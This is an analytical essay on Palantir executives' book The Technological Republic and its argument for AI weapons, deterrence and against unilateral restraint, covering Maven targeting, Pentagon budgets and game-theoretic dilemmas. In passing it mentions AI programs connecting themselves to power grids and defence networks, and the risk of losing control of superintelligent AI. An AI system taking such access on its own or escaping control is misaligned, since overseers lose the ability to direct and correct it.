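# Karp and Zamiska's case for AI weapons: deterrence, the atomic-bomb analogy and the argument against restraint

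## The book, its authors and the case in outline

*The Technological Republic* is a political treatise by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, two executives of the American software company Palantir. Crown Currency published it in February 2025 under the subtitle *Hard Power, Soft Belief, and the Future of the West*, and it became a bestseller in the United States and Britain. Karp and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley has wasted its talent on consumer products and should return to the partnership with government that it grew out of. In the part of the book about war, they argue that the United States and its allies should build AI weapons, meaning weapons and targeting systems that depend on artificial intelligence. They say these weapons are for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the adversary expect to lose more than it would gain.

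### Karp, Zamiska and Palantir

Karp co-founded Palantir in 2003 and is its chief executive. He graduated from Stanford Law School and has a doctorate in social theory from Goethe University in Frankfurt. Zamiska, a Yale Law School graduate, is Palantir's head of corporate affairs and legal counsel to the office of the chief executive. He also sits on the board of the Palantir Foundation for Defense Policy & International Affairs. According to Fortune (2025), Karp writes his quarterly letters to Palantir's shareholders with Zamiska. They treat the book as an extension of the company, writing in the preface that Palantir's software at work in the world is the "action" and that the book offers "the beginnings of an articulation of the theory".

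Palantir began by building counterterrorism software for American intelligence agencies. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report to US regulators, describes four main platforms. Gotham is the one most closely tied to defence and intelligence. It combines data from many sensors and sources in near real time, gives commanders a single picture of the battlefield, and passes analysts' work to the people who plan and carry out missions. A newer platform, AIP, connects large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to a customer's own data and operations. Palantir also works on military hardware. The US Army awarded it and the weapons maker Anduril a combined $192 million in orders for TITAN, an intelligence ground station, and expects eight of them within 18 months, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026).

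The product closest to the book's subject is the Maven Smart System. It belongs to Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance imagery and help find targets. Google once worked on the programme, but decided not to renew its contract after more than 3,000 people signed a letter from Google employees against it in 2018. Palantir "jumped in to fill the gap", as Fortune (2023) put it.

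The system has since become ordinary equipment. Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) that a five-year contract in May 2024 opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record, a status that brings stable funding, in a memo of 9 March 2026 obtained by DefenseScoop (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that wider licensing took effect on 1 October.

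Maven merges separate streams of data and intelligence so that commanders can move faster through what soldiers call the kill chain, the steps between identifying a target and attacking it. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January. A Pentagon research official connected the rise with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both men were promoting the system at a conference. Their figures are good evidence that AI targeting software is now central to how the United States fights. The count of targets struck is much weaker evidence of success, because it doesn't show how many were the right targets or what the strikes achieved.

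Palantir therefore gains when governments accept the book's argument. In 2025, government customers provided about $2.4 billion of its $4.5 billion revenue, or 54 per cent. That share includes civilian bodies such as health authorities, so the military part is smaller. Karp (2023) acknowledged that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and added that the interests of company and country are "fundamentally aligned". This stake is a reason to check claims that rest on the authors' word and to look at what they leave out, though it does not make the argument wrong. In an excerpt adapted from the book for the online publication The Free Press, Karp and Zamiska present the Google protest as a cautionary tale but do not mention that Palantir took on the work.

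### From a newspaper essay to 22 points

The case developed over four texts in a little less than three years. The first, "Our Oppenheimer Moment: The Creation of A.I. Weapons", was a guest essay in The New York Times of 25 July 2023, signed by Karp alone. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and Karp quoted his later testimony that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they build it first and argue about its use afterwards. Karp wrote that AI engineers had reached "a similar crossroads", the "Oppenheimer moment" of the headline, and had to choose whether to go on developing a technology whose power they did not yet fully grasp.

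Karp argued in 2023 that AI development should continue, but he was also worried about it. He called fears about AI "not unjustified" and described large language models as opaque even to the people who build them. He wanted engineers and regulators to restrict AI programs' ability to connect themselves to electrical grids, defence networks and air traffic control. He opposed a halt, including the six-month pause proposed in an open letter with over 33,000 signatures, because he believed that adversaries would not stop and that the West would suffer for hesitating.

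This essay already contains much of the later case. Karp wrote that free societies need hard power, the ability to get one's way by force or the threat of it. He borrowed from the game theorist Thomas Schelling the idea that the power to hurt is a bargaining asset. He also criticized engineers who will write software to place advertisements but not for the US Marines.

A second essay, published in The Washington Post on 25 June 2024, discussed the role American technology companies should play in building AI weapons. The AI Daily Brief, a podcast, devoted an episode to reading and discussing it.

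The book added a history, which fills most of chapter 1, and a programme. Karp and Zamiska recall that Silicon Valley grew through military work. In their account, Fairchild, whose semiconductor division helped make personal computers possible, built equipment for CIA spy satellites from the late 1950s, and Santa Clara County in California produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles for a time after the Second World War. They argue from this history that the technology sector has an "affirmative obligation" to support the state that made its rise possible.

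Part I, "The Software Century", deals with weapons. Its four chapters are "Lost Valley", "Sparks of Intelligence", "The Winner's Fallacy" and "End of the Atomic Age", and they take up about a quarter of the text. The other three parts deal with the loss of shared belief among American elites, the working culture of Palantir and similar companies, and the rebuilding of a national project. The publisher's free sample ends in chapter 1. For the later chapters, the Free Press excerpt is the fullest statement of the weapons argument that Karp and Zamiska have released outside the book, and reviewers have summarised the rest.

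In that excerpt, Karp and Zamiska call for a new Manhattan Project, a joint effort of government and the software industry to build AI weapons on the model of the wartime atomic-bomb programme. They announce a "software century" in which aircraft carriers and fighter jets become accessories to software. They expect that swarms of drones will soon be able to find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. As evidence of neglect, they cite the Defense Department's budget request for 2024, which set aside $1.8 billion for AI out of $886 billion, or 0.2 per cent. That share is small, but the percentage alone cannot show whether it is too small, because if AI weapons are as cheap as they say, a little money could buy a good deal.

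Karp's 2023 essay likened AI to nuclear arms in its potential to shape the politics of a century. The 2025 book also expands this comparison, claiming that the atomic age "is now coming to a close" and that software will replace the bomb as this century's deterrent. This much larger claim needs evidence about how AI weapons would affect an adversary's decision to attack, as well as evidence that they are powerful.

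The fourth text is the shortest and has probably reached the most people. On 18 April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the book, on X. Four days later the post had 32 million views (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*). The points cover religion, crime, public pay and the worth of different cultures, and critics attacked the summary as authoritarian (DW, 2026, *Palantir*). Several points concern weapons directly. Palantir argues that hard power is built on software (point 4) and that someone will build AI weapons in any case, so the question is "who will build them and for what purpose" (point 5). It compares software for the Marines to a better rifle (point 7), declares that a new era of deterrence built on AI is beginning (point 12) and credits American power with the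 long absence of war between great powers (point 14).

Points 4 and 5 repeat sentences from the 2023 essay word for word. Palantir labels all the points as excerpts from the book, so the same sentences have now appeared in a newspaper, a bestseller and a corporate post. Karp, or Karp and Zamiska, published the earlier versions under their own names, but the company published the post. The 22 points omit the barriers around autonomous software that Karp asked for in 2023. The weapons argument now appears alongside a proposal to consider moving away from an all-volunteer army and a demand to undo the post-war disarmament of Germany and Japan.

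### The case as premises and a conclusion

Without the history and the cultural criticism, the argument comes down to this:

1. AI will decide the wars of this century.
2. Adversaries will build AI weapons whether or not the United States does.
3. Only a credible threat of force keeps the peace.
4. Free societies need that threat in order to survive.
5. Therefore engineers and the state must build AI weapons together.

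How far the evidence supports Karp and Zamiska's case depends on what counts as an AI weapon. In chapter 1 they mean "unmanned drone swarms and robots", which they expect to dominate the coming battlefield. The 2023 essay covered a broader class of tools, including software for choosing targets and planning missions, which is mostly what Palantir sells. Maven, for example, helps commanders pick targets for weapons that already exist. Its spread through the US military is therefore evidence that targeting software is valuable, but only indirect evidence that autonomous swarms will dominate.

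The campaign against Iran gives some support to the prediction that AI will decide wars, if Stanley is right about what Maven contributed. But Stanley named supply as a problem for the Pentagon. He said the department had underestimated how long wars last, and he was unsure whether its logistics could sustain such a pace of strikes for months or years. Each of the 13,000 targets needed a munition and something to deliver it. Faster software raises the demand for that hardware, which counts against the idea that ships and aircraft are becoming accessories.

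Karp says bluntly that adversaries "will proceed." The argument works only if rivals will build AI weapons regardless of what the United States does; their interest in such weapons is not enough. If China builds them partly because America does, American choices affect the size of the threat, and the premise as stated is false.

Karp and Zamiska's wording varies on whether peace always depends on a credible threat. Karp wrote in 2023 that the preconditions of a durable peace "often come only from a credible threat of war", which leaves room for treaties, trade and diplomacy to help keep the peace. The book includes Alfred Nobel's stronger remark that terror is the only thing that will ever prevent nations from starting wars, and this version makes the conclusion feel urgent. A threat deters when the other side believes that the defender both can and will carry it out, so a secret weapon,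 or one that its owner would not dare to use, adds little. Karp and Zamiska's case therefore requires AI weapons to be visible and believable to an enemy as well as effective.

The premise about free societies is the least technical. Karp argues that moral appeal alone has never been enough for democracies to prevail, and that the belief in a permanent victory of liberal democracy has made the West complacent. This supports having armed forces in general, but it supports AI weapons in particular only when combined with the prediction about AI.

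If all four premises hold, they would show that the United States should have AI weapons, but not who should make them. A government can hire its own programmers or buy from willing companies. To fill this gap, Karp and Zamiska also claim that Silicon Valley owes a debt to the country, and that many of the people most capable of building the software are also the most reluctant to work with the military. The claim about debt is a moral one and doesn't depend on any argument about drones. The claim about reluctance is easier to test, and Project Maven is the obvious test case. Google's employees won their protest in 2018, but the programme went ahead without them under a willing contractor. Eight years later it has more than 100,000 users. Karp and Zamiska could reply that it would have come sooner or worked better with Google's engineers, but they would have to show that.

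## The atomic-bomb analogy and AI as a deterrent

Karp and Zamiska's claim that software will be this century's deterrent depends on a comparison with the atomic bomb. The comparison holds only if AI weapons share the features that made countries afraid to attack a nuclear power.

### From Trinity to the drone swarm

Karp and Zamiska start with the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project exploded the first nuclear weapon in the New Mexico desert. Oppenheimer reportedly wondered that morning whether something so destructive might contribute to a lasting peace. He was thinking of Alfred Nobel, the Swedish industrialist, who had hoped that his invention of dynamite would end wars. According to the 2024 Washington Post essay, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *American tech companies need to help build AI weaponry*, Nobel saw dynamite used in bombs and told a friend that still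 more capable weapons would be the best guarantee of peace. His remark about terror comes from that exchange. He died in 1896, and the two world wars of the next half-century counted against his theory.

Karp and Zamiska then point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that there has been no third world war. The historian John Lewis Gaddis calls this absence of war between great powers "the long peace." Karp and Zamiska include a chart of battle-related deaths per 100,000 people worldwide from 1946 to 2016.

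Schelling's idea of the power to hurt explains how deterrence works. A country that can inflict great pain may never need to, because its opponents will bargain to avoid it. In a book passage published by Semafor, Karp and Zamiska quote his description of this as "vicious diplomacy, but diplomacy". Karp had also quoted Schelling in 2023 on the need for violence to be anticipated if it is to coerce anyone, a condition that matters a good deal for software.

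Karp and Zamiska infer from this history that AI will now serve as a deterrent, as the bomb did. They concede that it would be "unreasonable to give all of the credit to a single weapon", and they also credit American military supremacy.

### Whether AI decides wars, and what the Pentagon pays for it

Karp and Zamiska's case for deterrence depends on AI being the decisive military technology, because a weapon that doesn't change who wins would do little to deter an attacker. They argue that drone swarms are cheap and that the software directing them will matter more than any single machine, including aircraft carriers and jets. On this view, the 0.2 per cent of its 2024 budget request that the Pentagon set aside for AI was far too little.

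That complaint is now out of date, at least against the Pentagon. Its fiscal 2027 request includes $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The year before, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The $53.6 billion is 3.7 per cent of the $1.45 trillion total given in the *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. This category is much wider than the book's because it includes the drones themselves. The $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing that Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* is a closer match. It is 2 per cent of the total, ten times the share that Karp and Zamiska complained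 about.

Congress has been much less enthusiastic. Officials planned to get most of the drone increase through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27* (2026). Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026) reported that by June, Senate appropriators doubted there would be another reconciliation bill. Their draft for 2027, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, compared with the more than $70 billion the Pentagon had requested.

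The same draft provides $42 billion for shipbuilding, including work on refuelling a carrier, and funds 25 additional F-35 fighters, so the senators who write the budget apparently don't yet regard ships and jets as accessories. Karp and Zamiska would say this proves that the defence establishment is decades out of date, and perhaps it does. But budgets reflect what officials believe about future wars, and neither the Pentagon's enthusiasm nor the Senate's caution is evidence about who would win one.

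### The bomb and the long peace

The book's chart only weakly supports the claim that the bomb kept the peace. It begins in 1946, after Hiroshima, so it offers no comparison with the world before nuclear weapons. It ends in 2016, six years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also divides deaths by world population, which roughly tripled in those 70 years, so a war that killed the same number of people would look about a third as deadly in 2016 as in 1946. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset warned in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that dividing war deaths by world population nearly always produces an apparent decline, even if war itself has not changed, because population has grown so fast.

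Clauset also tested the long peace directly, in work first published in 2018. He examined the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large". From 1823 to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, five began, or one every 12.8 years, which looks like a clear improvement.

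But the sizes of wars vary so much that long quiet stretches occur by chance. To find out how often, Clauset simulated histories that kept the dates of the 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real list, so that the danger of war did not change in 1945 or at any other time. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. He also estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years from 2003 before chance became an implausible explanation by the usual 95 per cent standard. With no large wars at all, that point would come only a few decades sooner.

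These results don't show that the bomb had no effect. A test that needs another century to detect a change will miss many real ones, and Clauset rules out only a dramatic shift. He also counted wars between any states, while Gaddis's long peace is about great powers. Karp and Zamiska could also reply that nuclear deterrence was only supposed to prevent attacks on countries that have the bomb or are protected by an ally's, not every war. That is a fair answer, but it means that their chart, which covers the whole world, gives their argument very little support.

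It also does not rule out other explanations. A summary published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs lists several: the spread of democracy and trade, peacekeeping, and international agreements against wars of aggression. According to a scholarly discussion of his book on H-Diplo/ISSF, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no general rise or fall in the frequency of war between states since 1816, though he did find pockets of peace such as Western Europe after 1945. Western Europe had American nuclear protection, but it also had democracy, trade and a strong wish not to repeat the war, so its experience alone cannot show how much each contributed to the peace.

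Karp and Zamiska's concession about the "single weapon" is sensible, but it changes the analogy more than they acknowledge. If American supremacy kept the peace, AI has to provide supremacy too. Yet the bomb's deterrent effect came mostly after 1949, when the Soviet Union also had the bomb and each side could destroy the other. Karp and Zamiska want AI to provide an advantage that will "constrain our adversaries", which is closer to the four years of American monopoly than to the four decades of standoff. The Washington Post essay raises a further difficulty by describing humanity's management of the bomb as "dozens of times nearly catastrophic". This suggests that the peace depended partly on luck, and that peace under a second technology of the same kind would too.

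### Showing a weapon without spoiling it

The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, used Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* to examine the problem of secret deterrents. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but some weapons become less effective once the enemy does. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examined how governments manage this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries. They found that a state is more likely to reveal a hidden capability if it could duplicate the capability, so that losing the secret matters less, and if the adversary might not manage to counter it.

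The bomb largely escaped this dilemma. After August 1945 everybody knew what it did, but knowing this did not help a city defend itself. The dilemma is worse for software. Karp wrote in 2023 that AI's capabilities were "far less visible but equally significant" compared with the bomb's. He meant this as a reason for urgency, but being less visible makes a weapon a worse deterrent.

The defence analyst Iskander Rehman made a related point in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, though the essay is mostly about AI far beyond human ability. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test with paper filters that caught radioactive particles, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it. There is no comparable way to detect an advance in AI. A rival may therefore underestimate American software and go ahead with an attack it would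 otherwise have abandoned.

Displaying the software can also help an enemy fool it. An enemy who learns how a targeting program recognises a missile launcher can build decoys that look like one. Rehman notes that both armies in Ukraine have deployed large numbers of decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment, so that the other side wastes ammunition on them.

Karp and Zamiska could reasonably reply, though this is a reconstruction, that a government can advertise a weapon's results while keeping its method secret. According to War on the Rocks, revealing the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* argues that a partial glimpse of a new weapon can even provoke a rival into spending money on the wrong defence. Stanley's public account of Maven's part in the strikes on Iran fits this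 pattern, since it told foreign governments what the system had helped to do but almost nothing about how. Software is also easy to replace, so a version the enemy has worked out need not stay in service long.

This reply satisfies Green and Long's condition about duplication better than most hardware could. Their condition about countermeasures is harder to meet. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney of the Pentagon's Joint Staff said in April 2026 that drones and the defences against them now change within weeks, DefenseScoop reported. If so, a demonstration in spring is poor evidence of the balance in autumn, and a government planning an attack can reasonably hope that its engineers will find a countermeasure in time.

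### Cheap weapons and uncertain harm

Drone swarms appeal to Karp and Zamiska partly because they are cheap, but their low price also makes them a strange successor to the bomb. Building the bomb took a large state programme working in isolation, whereas low-cost drones are already saturating international markets. Private companies lead the work on AI, and some publish their models openly. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Bracken (2026) expects no technological advantage to last very long, because rivals copy it or develop something better. If so, the United States would have to regain its lead in AI weapons every few months.

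A deeper difference is the size of the threat. Suppose an attacker has a chance p of winning, expects to gain G if it wins, and expects to suffer losses L. It should hold back when L is greater than p × G. Nuclear retaliation makes L so large that the attacker's estimate of p hardly matters, because even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs gaining almost any province or island. Drone swarms mostly lower p, because they threaten to defeat the invasion rather than destroy the invader's cities. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment. It can fail if leaders overrate their own army and attack anyway.

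Swarms can also lower C for the aggressor, since a government that loses machines instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to justify. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned war in the Texas National Security Review, tests predictions about such weapons against Thucydides' three motives for war: fear, honour and interest. Drones don't remove these motives and may make them easier to act on.

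Still, Karp and Zamiska's best answer here (again a reconstruction) is that deterrence by denial relies on threats an enemy can believe. A threat to sink landing craft is more credible than a threat to destroy Beijing or Moscow over a limited attack, which would be suicidal to carry out. Nuclear arsenals did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting a short clash in May 2025. AI weapons might deter the smaller attacks that the bomb has never reliably prevented. This is a plausible case for buying them to supplement nuclear weapons, but not to replace them.

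### The wars in Ukraine and Iran

Neither war is a clean test of deterrence. Ukraine built most of its drone force after Russia invaded in 2022, so those drones could not have prevented the invasion. The United States attacked Iran in 2026, which shows that it was willing to use AI-assisted force, but not whether such force would have stopped someone else from attacking first. Successful deterrence is hard to observe in any case, because the evidence for it is the absence of a war.

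The evidence from Ukraine is mixed on whether AI-enabled forces win. Whitney praised the Ukrainians for fighting drones with drones, cheaply and in large numbers, and said the American military had to learn from it. This supports Karp and Zamiska's view that cheap autonomous weapons are important. But years of rapid invention brought neither side a quick victory. The decoys Rehman describes help to explain why, since each improvement in finding targets gave the enemy a reason to get better at hiding them.

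The campaign against Iran is the stronger case for software, because Stanley credited the pace of strikes partly to Maven. But that year's operations also exposed weaknesses. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, praises the "tactical excellence" of American troops and their most advanced systems, then lists too few munitions, limited industrial capacity, slow buying of new technology and slow learning from modern battlefields. The last two problems resemble criticisms in *The Technological Republic*, and the shortage of munitions supports Stanley's concern about supply.

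In its budget overview, the Pentagon requested $47 billion for munitions, partly to "reestablish deterrence." It requested more than twice as much for next-generation technology and autonomy, so it was hardly neglecting software. But an adversary who counts American missiles and finds too few has a reason for confidence that targeting software cannot remove. Karp and Zamiska could answer that good software makes each missile more effective. That is probably true, but the number of targets struck doesn't prove it, because we would also need to know how many missiles an older system would have used for the same result.

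### Nuclear weapons under AI

Karp and Zamiska say that the atomic age is ending. Bracken, by contrast, believes that nuclear weapons are more deeply embedded in world politics now than they were in the Cold War, and that AI will unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces.

Bracken's argument is about mobile targets. Missiles on trucks and submarines survive because an enemy cannot keep track of them, and their survival makes nuclear deterrence stable. A country that is sure it can hit back after a surprise attack, known as a second strike, has no need to fire first in a crisis. Bracken uses car insurance to explain how AI threatens this stability. An insurer's phone app combines location, speed and braking data into a pattern of one driver's habits, which the insurer can use to tell whether the parent or the teenager is driving. AI can similarly combine satellite, drone and cyber data to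 follow a launcher or a ship. Bracken also lists aircraft carriers as targets, which gives some support to Karp and Zamiska's view that the major military hardware of the last century is under threat.

Rehman is less alarmed. He sees the hunt for nuclear forces as an old contest between hiders and finders, and expects AI to help both. A future system might detect a submarine from its wake or from tiny changes in water temperature, but the submarine's owner could respond with many underwater drones that imitate its signature. He concludes that AI will "accelerate and distort" deterrence without abolishing it. Governments unsure of the nuclear balance may build more weapons, or they may hesitate to strike first because they can't be certain of finding every enemy weapon. He worries more about speed, and about states that hand decisions to machines. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack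 on its nuclear command would trigger an automatic nuclear strike.

Bracken and Rehman disagree about how much danger lies ahead, but neither describes a world in which software has replaced nuclear weapons. The United States is also still spending on nuclear weapons, and the Senate draft adds $250 million for a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile and helps pay for a new ballistic-missile submarine.

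Karp and Zamiska might reply that they meant the decisive competition had moved to AI, and that if the United States fell behind, its own submarines would one day be exposed. That is a serious reason to invest in AI to protect the nuclear deterrent, but doing so carries a risk that their excerpts do not discuss. If China came to believe that American software could find its missiles, it would have a reason to build more of them or to fire them early in a crisis. Rehman advises American officials to tone down talk of AI wonder weapons because it could feed a nuclear competition with two rivals at once, and the United States may no longer have the money or the factories to dominate such a competition.

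## The argument against holding back while rivals build

Karp and Zamiska argue against unilateral restraint, which means declining to build a weapon without assurance that rivals will do the same. In their view, the United States might need AI weapons even if they deter less well than the bomb, because facing an enemy's AI weapons without any of its own could be worse. Karp wrote in 2023 that adversaries "will proceed" and that American hesitation "will be punished". If so, the United States can't prevent AI weapons from existing and can only decide whether to have them too. Palantir's 22-point summary therefore reduces the question to who will build them and for what purpose.

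### The pause letter and Karp's condition

Karp and Zamiska tend to treat three different policies as one. Pausing AI development means laboratories stop training more capable general models. Refusing AI weapons means keeping AI out of weapons while research continues. Under mutual limits, rivals accept the same restrictions and check each other's compliance. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in development, during which the US military could have continued building drones. In his essay, Karp rejects the letter and a few paragraphs later warns against hesitating over "military applications", without noting that the subject has changed.

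Some of Karp's objections were about the motives of people who wanted to slow down. He suspected that some of them distrusted the public's ability to weigh the risks, and he said that only those with "no products" wanted a pause, according to the BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West*. Even if true, neither charge would show that a pause was a bad idea.

His argument about rivals is better. He told the BBC that the race would not stop if the West slowed down, because other countries, "especially our adversaries", "cannot afford for us to have this advantage". But this implies that rivals are building partly because America is, which weakens the claim that they will proceed regardless.

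By 2026 Karp was making his support for restraint conditional on what rivals do. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, reported him saying in March that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build such products. He added that they will build them, and called this a fact, not an opinion. In a stronger version of the remark, Karp says that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely". *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-generated article, took this version from a post on X and gives conflicting dates for it. *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (Sina Finance, 2026) carried the same words in Chinese in September, along with his charge that people who want a pause are in effect asking for the adversary to win. Neither outlet names the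 original interview, so Mathews's wording in Fortune is safer to rely on.

In both versions, Karp's opposition to restraint depends on what rivals do. He objects to one-sided restraint, which leaves room in principle for mutual restraint. He also told CNBC that his "general bias" is that AI is dangerous, according to OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*.

### Guardrails and autonomous weapons

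Karp also accepted some limits without waiting for rivals. In a 2023 essay, for example, he proposed guardrails to restrict how AI programs connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. He also wanted systems that would help people and software work together, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". Fortune (2024) reported that a year later he argued that the Pentagon should develop autonomous weapons at full speed, because the United States would "very likely" have to fight China, Russia and Iran at once.

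These positions can fit together. A drone swarm is useless unless someone connects it to a defence network, but an officer can do that deliberately and set the area, the time and the kind of target. Karp's guardrails would then forbid only software that connects itself without permission. Karp leaves unclear how much control "subordinate" requires. If dozens of drones attack a ship, an officer may be able to switch on the defences but not approve each shot. The machine is subordinate in the sense that someone gave it the task, though nobody checks its decisions.

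Military competition will push towards this looser kind of control. Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy*, quotes Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden: "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." If Kendall is right, requiring human approval is a form of unilateral restraint, and Karp's argument that rivals will not wait applies to it as much as to a pause. Karp can more easily accept guardrails around civilian power grids and air traffic control, since a country gains little in battle by giving AI unchecked control of its own infrastructure. His reasoning therefore allows limits that create little military disadvantage, but makes it harder to justify limits that slow a country's forces down.

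In 2026 Karp told Mathews that he was "totally in favor" of restricting how domestic agencies use AI, and that Silicon Valley should form a consortium to set the terms, but that the military should have "wide license". He made a similar proposal at a conference held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to a transcript of The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), his model was Hollywood's film ratings, which the studios introduced because they expected Washington to rate films badly. For the battlefield he wanted a presumption in favour of whatever brings American soldiers home safely. That priority is understandable, but it gives little guidance on how far to trust an autonomous weapon.

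### Two versions of the dilemma

A pair of small tables shows how much the argument depends on what each side wants. They are an illustration and do not come from Karp and Zamiska. Each country either restrains itself or builds AI weapons, and each outcome gets a score from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American score first and the Chinese score second. In the version that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome is to be the only one with the weapons:

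| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by building, whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If China builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both build and get 2 each, even though both would prefer to hold back together and get 3 each.

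Now suppose that each country likes mutual restraint best, perhaps because even a country that is ahead has to live with accidents, false alarms and a frightened rival:

| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The right choice now depends on how much the United States trusts China to hold back. If p is the chance that China does, holding back gives the United States 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average, and building gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is greater than one half. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this kind of contest a "trust dilemma". They argue that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is one, because even the winner would risk a great-power war or losing control of its AI.

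If Karp is right that rivals will build no matter what, p is zero and building is the better choice in both tables. The argument is valid, so critics have to attack the premise. Karp's conditional remark suggests the preferences of a trust dilemma, since he would accept heavy constraints if his rivals did. Other statements fit the prisoner's dilemma better. In a passage of the book that Hartung quotes, Karp and Zamiska call for a new Manhattan Project "to retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI. In Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025), Karp says that the world's chance of survival rises as America becomes "stronger, more dominant". If exclusive control is the goal, the United States would want to build even if China had credibly promised not to.

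The threshold of one half also depends on how badly a country suffers when it holds back alone. If that outcome scores −5 instead of 1, restraint makes sense only when p is above seven eighths. Karp's warning that hesitation will be punished matters most here, because a large enough penalty makes even a fairly trustworthy rival too risky to trust. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give a reason to think the penalty has a limit. They argue that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory, though it would lose much of its power to protect others, for example against Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Americans at home might therefore find restraint a tolerable risk even if it frightened Taiwan.

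Some of Karp's allies go further and call the contest zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Katherine Boyle, a general partner at a16z, said on stage with him that Washington understands this about AI and Silicon Valley does not. He agreed that "in the world it's zero sum". Boyle and Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, also defended the case for AI weapons in The Washington Post in July 2026. Both have a stake in the debate, since Stephens's company sells such weapons and Boyle's firm invests in defence start-ups. The zero-sum claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Karp's case. In a zero-sum contest, neither an agreement nor avoiding a war could benefit both sides, but Schelling's account of deterrence, on which Karp relies, assumes that both sides have something to lose.

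### What China builds and what it says

China's military programme gives Karp's premise considerable support. The Chinese military displayed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at its parade in Beijing in September 2025. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters examined Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found the military and its suppliers working on AI for target recognition, battlefield planning and drone swarms. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Patents and trade displays are better evidence of intentions than of working weapons, but they make it very unlikely that China would stop because the United States did.

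China's diplomatic position leaves it room to keep developing autonomous weapons. Its officials promise to keep weapons under human control, and in 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper classed autonomous weapons as "unacceptable" only if they were lethal, operated without any human control, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and expanded their own abilities through learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by supporting a ban on it.

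But from Beijing, the United States does not look very different. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain endorsed a non-binding declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons, and that neither China nor the United States did. American forces used AI targeting software at scale in Iran that spring, and the Pentagon asked for tens of billions of dollars for autonomous systems. A Chinese official could conclude from this that America "will proceed". The evidence shows that both countries are building, but not what China would do if the United States offered a serious agreement, because neither government has tested one.

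### How long a lead would last

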